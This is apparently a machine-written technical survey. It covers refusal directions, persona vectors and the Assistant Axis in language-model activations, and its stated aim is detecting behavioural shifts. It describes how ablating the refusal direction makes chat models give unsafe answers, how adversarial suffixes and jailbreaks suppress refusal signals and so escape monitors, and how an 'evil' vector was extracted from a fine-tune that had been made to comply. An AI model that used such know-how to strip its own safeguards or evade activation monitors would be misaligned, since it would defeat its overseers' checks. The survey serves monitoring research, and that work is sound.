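# Activation directions for refusal and persona as precedents for detecting behavioural shifts in language models

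## What it means to read behaviour from a model's activations

Activations are the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes text. Researchers have found that some patterns in them track what the model is doing, such as whether it is about to refuse a request or which character it is playing. A monitor can therefore check a model's activations as well as its words, but it needs a reference to compare them with. That reference can come from examples of the behaviour the monitor should detect, or just from activations recorded while the model processes ordinary inputs.

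### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its answer one token at a time. Most current language models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). For each token, the model keeps a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's embedding (its initial vector) and the outputs of all the layers so far.

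Each layer makes its addition in two steps, which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write out as a pair of equations. In words:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

For monitoring, an activation is the vector for one token at one layer. Within each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to this vector, and then a simple network called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's vector separately. Because of attention, the vector at the last token of a request can carry information about the whole request, so the final tokens before the answer are a natural place to read activations.

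The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. No single entry needs to mean anything, because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole space along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would not change the model's behaviour. Researchers looking for meaning in the residual stream therefore mostly look for directions, which are particular weighted combinations of all the entries.

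### Concepts as directions

The idea that a direction can represent a concept is older than current models. Earlier systems assigned a vector to each word, and subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", then adding the vector for "woman", gave a result close to the vector for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularised a more general version of this idea, called the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, each concept that a network represents has its own direction in activation space. The more strongly a concept is present, the further the activation extends along that direction, and the contributions of different concepts add together.

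A model can use more such directions than its activations have dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) reports that the number of concepts a model can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons, even assuming the network can only read them back linearly. Because the directions are only nearly at right angles to one another, the presence of one concept looks like a faint trace of others. A monitor's reading along one direction therefore includes a little noise from whatever else the text is about.

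Researchers dispute how far the linear representation hypothesis holds, partly because they mean different things by it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak form, in which they represent some features that way. The strong form is false, because GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week on a circle, and several other models represent the numbers used in two-digit addition on a spiral. Many examples support the weak form, but it is hard to refute because its defenders can say that any counterexample is not one of the features it covers. Lee and colleagues propose specifying the model, layer, feature and dataset before asking whether a representation is linear. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026)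 likewise concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses rather than a single one.

Whether a probe finds a feature can depend on how the researcher defines it. In one experiment in the survey, a small model was trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes, which are classifiers that take a weighted sum of an activation's entries, distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but identified which stones belonged to the player about to move with 99% accuracy. A researcher who tried only the colours would have reported that the model did not represent the board linearly. Results about behaviour also depend on the choice of feature. In addition, a "refusal" direction is specific to one model, one layer and one set of examples, so researchers need to check it again when any of these changes.

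A probe may also recover a concept that the model does not use in producing its answer. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) therefore grades the evidence for a direction. Correlation shows only that the reading varies with the concept. Stronger tests push activations along the direction to see whether behaviour changes accordingly, remove the direction to see whether the behaviour stops, or remove and restore it to see whether the behaviour returns. A monitor can rely on correlation while the correlation holds, but if the model does not use the direction, the model's behaviour can change while the reading stays the same.

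Tests of this kind came out of work on activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. Methods before 2023 were laborious. One used a separately trained classifier to push the activations, and another ran an optimisation for every new vector. In August 2023 Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced a simpler method, activation addition, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. It subtracts the activations for one prompt ("Hate") from those for its opposite ("Love"), then adds a multiple of the difference while the model responds to a different prompt. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%. In October Zou and colleagues introduced the term representation engineering for a wider programme of reading concepts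 from activations and controlling them. In December Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced noise by averaging over hundreds of prompt pairs instead of using one. Each pair repeated the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end, and the questions covered seven behaviours. The effects varied by behaviour. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept changes to oneself) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector should have raised the probability of the sycophantic answer, but lowered it slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60.

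One reason to read a model's activations as well as its output comes from Zou and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama 2 Chat models picked the true answer 32% of the time on average under the standard scoring, which uses the probability the model gives each option. Asking the models to rate the truth of each option raised this to 47%, and using a direction for truthfulness, read from the activations, raised it to 57–61%. Zou and colleagues attribute much of the gap to dishonesty on the models' part. The results are also consistent with a weaker conclusion, that the activations hold usable information that the standard scoring misses, which is enough to make monitoring worth trying.

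### Two senses of behavioural shift

A behavioural shift is a departure from a model's usual behaviour, and there are two kinds. In the first, the model stays the same but an input makes it act unusually. For example, a user may persuade it to answer requests it normally refuses, or a long role-play may lead it to adopt another character. This kind of shift is limited to that conversation and doesn't affect other users.

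In the other case, further training has changed the model itself, so it responds differently to the same inputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives a harmless example. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base, which was trained only to continue text, names George W. Bush and then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further for use as an assistant, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops. The training was meant to produce this change, but further training can also cause changes that nobody intended.

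To detect a shift caused by an unusual input, a monitor compares activations from one conversation with a reference from the same model. To detect a shift caused by training, a developer can run the same prompts through the old and new models and compare their average activations. However, the old reference may no longer fit, because training can move the activations for every input, even where behaviour has not changed. Both causes can also act together, as when training plants a behaviour that only certain inputs trigger.

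### Two ways to build a detector

The contrastive method starts from a named behaviour. Researchers collect examples that show the behaviour and examples that don't, then subtract the average activation of the second set from that of the first. This difference in means serves as a behaviour direction. The refusal direction and the persona vectors for character traits both come from such contrasts. To monitor a model with a behaviour direction, researchers compute the projection score, which is the component of a new activation along that direction.

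The alternative needs only normal inputs to set up, and the behaviour does not have to be named in advance. It uses calibration data, which are inputs collected before deployment, to estimate where activations usually fall, then flags any that fall elsewhere. However, a flag does not identify what kind of departure occurred, and activations for a harmless request on a rare topic may fall as far from the usual region as those for a harmful one.

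Some methods lie between the two. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) takes the average activation for a set of target texts and subtracts the average over a sample of general training text, so the method needs examples of the behaviour but not of its opposite.

In a toy example with two numbers per activation, suppose four ordinary inputs give the activations (7, 7), (1, 1), (5, 3) and (3, 5), whose mean is (4, 4), and a set of requests the model refuses has the mean (8, 1). The difference in means is (4, −3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.8, −0.6). A new activation (6, 2) then has the projection score 0.8 × 6 − 0.6 × 2 = 3.6. The ordinary mean scores 0.8 and the refusal mean 5.8, so with a threshold halfway between them, at 3.3, the new input falls on the refusal side.

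The four activations from ordinary inputs, measured from their own mean, are (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The variance of each coordinate, its average squared deviation, is 5. The covariance, the average product of the two deviations, is (9 + 9 − 1 − 1) / 4 = 4. It is positive, so the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the variances and covariance to find the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of most remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Here the first principal component is the rising diagonal, with variance 9, and the second is the falling diagonal, with variance 1.

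A normal-input basis keeps the leading components and drops the rest. If it keeps only the rising diagonal, it can reproduce any activation on that line through the mean, and what it cannot reproduce is the remainder. The new activation (6, 2) deviates from the mean by (2, −2), which has no component along the rising diagonal. The whole deviation is remainder, with length 2.8, twice the largest remainder among the ordinary inputs. Two further activations show where the methods part:

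| Activation | Projection score | Length of remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary inputs | −0.6 to 2.2 | 0 to 1.4 |
| (6, 2) | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| (2, 6) | −2.0 | 2.8 |
| (10, 10) | 2.0 | 0 |

The remainder is the same length for (2, 6) and (6, 2), although (2, 6) lies on the opposite side from refusal and has a lower projection score than any ordinary input. Both detectors miss (10, 10), which is twice as far from the mean as any calibration point but lies on the line spanned by the basis. Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the mean in units of normal variation along each direction, would detect it.

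PCA can be applied to paired or unpaired activations. Zou and colleagues apply it to the differences between paired activations and use the first component as their behaviour direction, whereas a normal-input basis comes from ordinary, unpaired activations. A direction of large variation does not have to concern behaviour. When Panickssery and colleagues plotted their multiple-choice data with PCA, they could always separate the activations by whether the answer letter was A or B. Separation by behaviour appeared only about a third of the way through the layers, and for refusal in the 7-billion-parameter model it appeared suddenly, between layers 9 and 10.

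### Scoring a detector

Either kind of detector produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it flags an input. At a given threshold, the false-positive rate is the share of normal inputs that the detector flags, and recall is the share of abnormal inputs that it flags. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

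AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it does not depend on a threshold, but a working monitor has to use one, and abnormal inputs may be rare. In a set of 100,000 normal conversations and 10 abnormal ones, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would raise 1,009 alarms, of which 9 would be for abnormal conversations.

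## The refusal direction and how it was found

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests by training on examples that pair such requests with refusals, many of which open with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". In 2024 Arditi and colleagues examined 13 open chat models and found in each a behaviour direction that controls refusal. Later studies of refusal have mostly reused their method.

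### From prompts to candidate directions

The method needs two sets of instructions, one harmful and one harmless. Arditi and colleagues drew 128 harmful training prompts from three public collections of requests that a model should decline, such as asking for phishing scam ideas. They drew 128 harmless training prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions such as "Put together a memorial day speech". They used another 32 prompts of each kind as a validation set to choose among candidate directions.

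Software wraps each instruction to a chat model in a template, whose fixed markers show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The markers that follow the instruction are called post-instruction tokens. They are the same for every request, but their activations carry information about the particular request, and the model processes them just before it writes its first word.

For every layer and every post-instruction token, the researchers averaged the activations over the harmful training prompts, did the same for the harmless ones, and subtracted:

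r = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five post-instruction tokens, which gives 160 candidate vectors. Each vector's length is the distance between the two means, so adding it to an activation moves the activation by the average gap between harmless and harmful prompts.

### Choosing one vector by its effect

To choose among the candidates, Arditi and colleagues tested what each one did to the model's behaviour. Generating full answers for every candidate would have been slow, so they used the probability P that the model's next token is one that usually opens its refusals, such as "I" for Llama 3. They converted this into log-odds:

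refusal metric = log(P / (1 − P))

A value of 0 means even odds, and a positive value means that a refusal is more likely than not.

The researchers chose the candidate direction whose removal from the activations lowered the refusal metric on harmful prompts the most, provided it met three conditions. With the direction added, the average metric on harmless prompts had to be above 0. Removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts nearly unchanged, with an average KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) below 0.1. The direction also had to come from outside the last fifth of the layers, where removing a direction might simply stop the model from producing a word such as "I".

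In Llama 3 8B, the chosen vector came from layer 12, at the first token after the instruction. Removing its direction brought the average metric on harmful prompts to −9.7, or a refusal probability of about 0.006%. Adding the vector brought the metric on harmless prompts to 7.7, or 99.95%. In Llama 3 70B, adding the vector brought it to only 0.13, or about 53%. In nine of the 13 models, the chosen vector came from the last token before the answer. Its depth ranged from about a quarter to more than three quarters of the way through the layers.

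### Adding and removing the direction

Activation addition uses the vector r at its full length:

x′ = x + r

Here x is the original activation and x′ the changed one. Arditi and colleagues made this change at every token, but only in the layer that r came from. Directional ablation uses the unit vector r̂, which is r divided by its length:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

The quantity in brackets is the projection score, so the formula subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the direction. The researchers made this subtraction at every token and every layer, because a later layer could otherwise add that part back.

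In the toy example from the previous section, r is (4, −3) and r̂ is (0.8, −0.6). The ordinary activation (5, 3) has a projection score of 2.2. Adding r moves it to (9, 0), with a score of 7.2. Ablating the activation (6, 2), whose score is 3.6, gives (3.12, 4.16), whose score is 0. Ablation erases the component along r̂ rather than returning it to its ordinary mean, which is 0.8 in this example. That could disturb the model on harmless prompts too, so the selection rule included a check on them.

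The main tests used new prompts: 100 harmful instructions in ten categories from the JailbreakBench benchmark, and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues searched each answer to a harmful request for stock refusal phrases, and separately used another model, Llama Guard 2, to classify it as safe or unsafe. The two results can differ. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, Llama 3 70B with the direction removed used no refusal phrase but explained that no such proof exists.

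Without intervention, the models refused nearly all harmful requests and typically answered the harmless ones. Ablating the direction lowered refusal rates and produced unsafe answers, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. The researchers conclude that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

Ablation stopped refusals with little sign of general damage to the model. In the largest model of each family, scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues think this may be because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to subjects that models refuse.

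### A displacement from harmless prompts

The mean that the method subtracts comes from harmless prompts, so the refusal direction already describes a departure from normal inputs. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, writes this out. Subtract the harmless mean from the activation for each harmful prompt, and the result is that prompt's displacement from normal. The average of these displacements is the refusal direction:

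average of (harmful activation − harmless mean) = harmful mean − harmless mean

A detector fitted only on harmless prompts could start from the same mean of harmless activations, but it would also use their spread around that mean, which the difference in means leaves out.

Averaging also hides how much the displacements differ. Labunets measures this with the stable rank, which divides the total squared length of the displacements by the part along their strongest common direction. It equals 1 if all the displacements lie on one line, and 5 if they spread evenly over five directions. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model whose activations have 2,048 entries, sets of 60 harmful prompts gave values of about 1 to 3. Harmful prompts therefore move activations in largely, but not exactly, the same way.

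The original experiment used 128 Alpaca instructions as its "normal" prompts. The harmful prompts differ from these in subject and phrasing as well as in harmfulness, so the vector obtained by subtraction includes any consistent difference between the two sets. Selecting the vector by its effect on behaviour finds a layer and token position at which it controls refusal, but does not remove any other differences it contains.

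### Harmful content or the decision to refuse

The difference mixes the harmfulness of the prompts with the model's refusal, which is especially important for a monitor. The prompts that Arditi and colleagues used were either harmful and refused or harmless and answered. For the validation and test sets, they used the refusal metric to drop harmful prompts that the model would probably answer and harmless ones it would probably refuse. Such data cannot distinguish a direction for harmful content from one for the decision to refuse. The researchers acknowledge that theirs could represent "harm" or "danger". In one example that fits this reading, Gemma 7B, with the vector added, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous".

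In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful prompts that models answered and harmless prompts that they refused. In Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, they compared the activations for these prompts with two means, one for harmful prompts that the model refused and one for harmless prompts that it answered. At the last token of the instruction, the answered harmful prompts were mostly closer to the mean for refused harmful prompts. At the last token of the chat template that follows the instruction, they were closer to the mean for answered harmless prompts. The refused harmless prompts showed the opposite pattern. The activations therefore grouped by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by whether the model refused at the end of the template.

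The chat template affects whether a model refuses. When Zhao and colleagues left out the template's post-instruction tokens, Llama 3 8B refused 59% of harmful requests, down from 96%. Refusal rates fell by less in the other two models.

They also took a direction from each position and tested its effect. After a harmless instruction, they added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, so the normal reply was "No". Adding the harmfulness direction shifted the reply towards "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction still produced "No", which is the correct answer but might also be the start of a refusal. This is good evidence that the two directions do different things, although adding the harmfulness direction to an ordinary instruction can also cause a refusal. Perceived harmfulness seems to influence the decision to refuse, so a successful refusal test is not enough to identify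 which of the two a direction represents.

Some of the original refusal vectors may represent harmfulness rather than refusal. For most models, Arditi and colleagues took the vector from the last token of the template, but for Llama 3 8B they took it from the token immediately after the instruction, next to the position where Zhao and colleagues find harmfulness.

The difference between harmfulness and refusal matters when an attacker gets a model to answer a harmful request. Arditi and colleagues tested one adversarial suffix, a string of text optimised to prevent refusal, on 128 harmful instructions to Qwen 1.8B. With a random suffix of the same length, the activations still pointed strongly along the refusal direction. With the adversarial suffix, their alignment with that direction dropped to about the level of harmless instructions. A monitor reading this direction would have correctly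 shown that the model was not about to refuse, but would have missed that the request was harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks (inputs designed to get past refusal) suppress the refusal signal while leaving much of the harmfulness signal in place. A monitor for dangerous requests should therefore read the harmfulness signal, while one for changes in the model's behaviour should read the refusal signal. Reading both would also show when one is present without the other.

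### What successful steering says about detection

A direction's projection score may be a poor detector of refusal even if adding the direction causes refusal and removing it prevents refusal. These causal tests make it unlikely that the score merely accompanies refusal in one dataset. But they show only that adding enough of the direction produces a refusal, and the amount needed may depend on the rest of the activation. Two requests with the same score could then have different outcomes, and no single threshold would separate them.

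The difference in means also does not account for how much activations vary along the direction for unrelated reasons. In the toy example, the two means are 5 apart along (0.8, −0.6). Ordinary activations have a standard deviation of 1.08 along that direction, so the gap is 4.6 standard deviations. If refused requests vary as ordinary ones do, the direction (0.72, −0.70) separates the two groups slightly better, with a gap of 5.0 standard deviations, because activations vary less along it. With real activations, the improvement could be much larger or negligible.

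*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared directions for detecting and changing truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The direction that best detected the concept differed from the one that best changed it in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The directions that steered best were closer to the difference in means. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports nearly the reverse for conflicts between instructions, such as one that asks for plain text and another that asks for JSON, a data format. In Llama 3.1 8B, a difference in means separated the cases best but steered poorly, scoring 0.156 on the paper's measure of successful steering, compared with 0.530 for the average of four separate probes. Neither method of finding a direction is reliably best for detection or for steering.

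The gap between detection and control also varies with the behaviour. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), one direction both controlled a model's output format and detected it with an AUROC of about 1. For hallucination, the direction that steered the model towards refusing had an AUROC of only about 0.7 as a detector, although another direction separated the same kinds of case perfectly.

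Two further studies find that behaviours that are easier to detect also tend to be easier to steer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds, across 36 datasets of behaviours, that the better a difference in means separates examples of a behaviour from their opposites, the more reliably it steers. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) finds the same relationship across several model families, but cautions that it is only a correlation. These results are compatible with the others because they compare behaviours with one another. For a single behaviour, the best direction for steering can still differ from the best one for detection.

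For refusal, successful steering is a good reason to try the projection score as a detector, but it doesn't show that the score is the best detector available. Arditi and colleagues selected the direction without measuring how well each candidate separated refused from answered requests. They also filtered out the mismatched prompts that would have made detection difficult.

### One direction or several

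The original claim concerns refusals of harmful requests, but models also decline requests that are incomplete, require abilities they lack, or treat them as human. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, using 32 prompts that called for refusal and 32 harmless ones per category. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In Gemma, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to 0. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete or unsupported requests.

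Adding any of these directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused. Joad and colleagues used 200 test prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that each unsteered model refused 50% of both kinds. In Gemma, every one of the 11 directions raised refusals to at least 92% for both. The model refused almost everything at that steering strength, which left little room for differences between directions to show. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which left Qwen's refusal rate on harmful prompts at 50%. The wording of refusals varied more than their frequency. Directions for requests that treat the model as human produced refusals stressing that it isn't, and those for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

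Ablation gave different results. On a common pool of harmful prompts that the models had refused, removing one category's direction turned at most 14% of Gemma's refusals into answers, at most 39% of Llama's, and between 1% and 74% of Qwen's. Removing a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories did so for 81% of Gemma's refusals, 70% of Llama's and 87% of Qwen's. So one direction can account for most refusals if it is computed from varied examples. The figures for individual categories are less certain, because Joad and colleagues also write that removing a general safety direction made safety refusals collapse. That is hard to reconcile with the common pool, where removing the same direction turned only 2–14% of refusals into answers.

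To explain why different directions have similar effects, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that express each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. They looked for entries that were active more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. A few of these entries recurred across categories, and more were specific to particular subjects or styles of refusal. Combinations of the selected entries closely reproduced the 11 category directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97. On this account, each category direction is a different mixture of partly shared components, and steering works through the shared part. The analysis covers only Gemma and Llama because no suitable autoencoder was available for Qwen.

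The number of directions may also depend on how developers train refusal. Labunets points out that refusals in training data often open with the same word. A training step on a refusal pushes the final layer's activation towards the output vector for the refusal's first token, and away from the average of all output vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. If every refusal opens with "I", every example pushes towards the same vector. In OLMo 2 1B, removing the refusal direction had almost no effect on the version trained only to continue text, which rarely refused anyway. Removing it had an effect on the version from the first stage of assistant training and a larger effect on later versions.

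To test the explanation, Labunets trained separate copies of the model on 40 harmless chemistry questions paired with refusals. The refusals used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, depending on the copy. Labunets then compared the earliest version of each copy that refused at least 60% of the time. Copies trained on more varied openings had displacements with a higher stable rank, and ablating a single direction reduced their refusals less. The experiment used one small model and did not test removing several directions at once, but it suggests that the concentration of refusal in one direction results partly from repetitive training data. A monitor that measures only one direction might work less well on a model that has learned many ways to refuse.

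### Refusal in reasoning models

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, so whether they refuse can be determined after the prompt ends. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied this in four open models. They generated up to 25 answers to each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, and computed directions by contrasting cases the model consistently refused with cases it consistently complied with. Harmful prompts appear on both sides of this contrast, so it is less likely than the original contrast to pick up harmful content alone.

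One direction came from the tokens at the end of the prompt and the other from the tokens of the reasoning. The cosine similarity between them was generally low, yet ablating either reduced refusals on 487 new prompts:

| Model | Refused without ablation | End-of-prompt direction removed | Reasoning direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
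| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

Ablation had less consistent effects and more side effects than in ordinary chat models. On 24 prompts that all four models normally refused, compliance after ablation varied widely, and removing the end-of-prompt direction from GPT-OSS-20B left 40% of its outputs unfinished. Removing the reasoning direction also typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5–30% of their original value, so the models seem to use that direction for other tasks too.

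Yamaguchi and colleagues did not measure how well either direction detects refusal, but their other experiments suggest a limit on any reading taken at the end of the prompt. They scored each answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, repeated answers to the same prompt had an average standard deviation of 0.21, which fell to 0.11 when they also fixed the chain of thought. Some outcomes depended on the first sentence of the chain of thought. For one request about identity theft, the average score was 0.98 over 15 attempts when the model opened by "trying to figure out" how someone might do it, and 0.00 when the opening began "someone is asking me". Because the prompt was the same, a reading taken before the reasoning began could not have distinguished the two cases.

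## Directions for personas and character traits

Researchers can often detect a coming refusal from the activations at the end of a prompt. Traits such as flattery or hostility appear throughout an answer, and a model may rarely show them unless something elicits them. Researchers therefore find directions for traits by instructing a model to behave in opposite ways and comparing the activations from its answers.

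### From a written description to a persona vector

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. As Lambert describes the method, it starts with a trait's name and a short description, such as "excessive agreeableness and flattery" for sycophancy. A second language model uses the description to write pairs of system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation. One prompt in each pair tells the model to show the trait, and the other tells it to suppress the trait. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) includes a template for this step. The template requests five pairs of prompts, 40 questions that might bring out the trait without naming it, and instructions for a judge, another language model that scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait.

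The model answers the same questions under both kinds of prompt. Some answers do not follow their instruction, so researchers use the judge to filter them. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, kept only answers that scored at least 50 both for matching the intended trait and for coherence, which left about 200 on each side. In the standard method, researchers then average the activations over all the tokens of each answer at one layer, and take a difference in means:

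persona vector = mean activation when showing the trait − mean activation when suppressing it

They do this at several layers and keep the vector that steers behaviour most strongly. In Lambert's example of a vector for "evil", adding 0.5 times the vector makes the model's advice slightly less ethical, and adding 2.5 times the vector produces extreme content.

Both sides use the same questions, so differences in subject largely cancel, unlike in the original contrast between harmful and harmless prompts. Other effects of the instructions can remain. If flattering answers also tend to be longer or more excited, the vector will partly reflect length or excitement.

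Persona vectors also lack a baseline of ordinary behaviour. The refusal direction starts from the mean activation for harmless prompts, but a persona vector starts from the mean for answers in which the model was told to suppress the trait. Ordinary answers may fall anywhere between that mean and the mean for answers that show the trait, so a monitor that uses a persona vector needs separate calibration data to establish which scores are usual.

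### Which traits yield a usable vector

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried the method on 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The traits came from clinical work, primary teaching, tasks for AI agents, and general personality and style. For each trait, they compared the judge's scores without steering and at the highest steering strength. They call a trait natural if it scores at least 70 without steering and gains no more than 10 points, and steerable if it starts below 70 and gains at least 10. A trait is intractable if it starts below 70 and its score barely changes, or if the model does not produce the answers needed to extract a vector.

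In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 natural and 1 intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable, 29 natural and 5 intractable, and "evil" could not be extracted. All nine agent traits, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were natural in both models. Exaggeration produced the largest gain in both.

Natural traits start near the top of the scale, so their scores have little room to rise. Zeng and colleagues did not systematically steer in the negative direction, so their results provide little evidence about whether these vectors could remove a trait or detect its loss. "Ethical" is one of the natural traits, and a developer might care more about a model becoming less ethical than about it exaggerating more.

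Zeng and colleagues could not extract an "evil" vector from gpt-oss-20b at first because the model refused to play an evil assistant, which left them without evil responses for the contrast. They instead extracted the vector from a public version of the model that had been fine-tuned to comply, then added it to the original. The average evil score reached 62 at the best layer, although individual answers varied widely. The model still sometimes refused in its chain of thought, after writing that its reasoning was heading towards harmful content. A developer may therefore be able to get a direction for a trait that a model refuses to display, if a less restricted version of the model exists. However, the study did not compare the vector with random ones of the same length, so some of the effect could come from disturbing the model in general. gpt-oss-20b also scored its own answers.

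### Combining trait vectors

If each trait has its own direction, adding the vectors for two traits should produce both. In *PERSONA* (2026), Feng and colleagues tested this with the Big Five, a standard model of human personality. They extracted ten vectors, one for each end of each dimension. The labels can mislead without their descriptions. The "careless" end of conscientiousness, for instance, describes someone spontaneous and comfortable with improvisation, which is milder than the word suggests.

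Lambert reports that vectors for opposite ends of a dimension pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.843 between "outgoing" and "solitary". The method makes this result more likely, since prompts that suppress one trait are likely to elicit something close to its opposite. Vectors from different dimensions were close to perpendicular. For nine of the ten vectors, the measured personality score rose almost linearly with steering strength. Adding the "inventive" and "outgoing" vectors together raised extraversion by 1.13 but openness by only 0.20.

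Zeng and colleagues found more interference when they tested all 171 pairs of their 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, adding both vectors at full strength in layer 20. They compared each trait's score with the one it reached when steered alone:

| Pair | Both traits kept | One trait dominated | Both traits fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
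| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 |

A fall here means a loss of more than 20 points. Zeng and colleagues conclude that natural traits act as anchors. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern may be that the model shows natural traits even without their vectors. Adding two full-strength vectors also disturbs the model more than adding one. If the two have equal lengths and lie at right angles, their sum is about 1.4 times as long as either. Adding one trait vector together with a random vector of the same length would show how much of the collapse comes from the length of the sum.

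### Building the Assistant Axis

A persona vector describes one trait. Lu and colleagues studied how whole characters are arranged in activation space, and where the default assistant lies among them, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from another language model, they listed 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. Each of the three models answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. One question asked how it viewed people who take credit for others' work.

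For comparison, they collected 1,200 default responses to the same questions. Four sets of responses used system prompts that told the model to respond as itself or said it was a language model, and a fifth set used no system prompt.

A judge sorted the responses for each role by whether the model played the role fully, played it somewhat while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it. Lu and colleagues discarded the last group. They computed a role vector for each of the other two groups that had at least ten responses, by averaging the middle-layer activations over response tokens. One role could therefore produce two vectors, and the total ranged from 377 for Llama to 463 for Qwen. Unlike a persona vector, a role vector is a plain average, with no opposite subtracted from it.

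Lu and colleagues subtracted the mean of all the role vectors from each one and applied PCA. It took 4 components to explain 70% of the variance in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The first component was similar in all three models, with characters such as the bard, trickster and ghost towards one end and evaluators, analysts and consultants towards the other. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the most extreme roles on a component, the default assistant was within 0.03 of the analyst end of the first component, but between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end on the other nine components they checked.

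They then defined the Assistant Axis directly, without PCA:

Assistant Axis = mean default activation − mean of the fully role-playing vectors

The cosine similarity between the vector from this subtraction and the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model, and above 0.60 at all layers. At a cosine of 0.71, about half of the vector's squared length lies along the component, so the two are related but far from identical. Lu and colleagues recommend the subtraction for other models, where the first component might not separate the assistant from other characters. The resulting vector still depends on the list of roles, since a different list would have a different mean.

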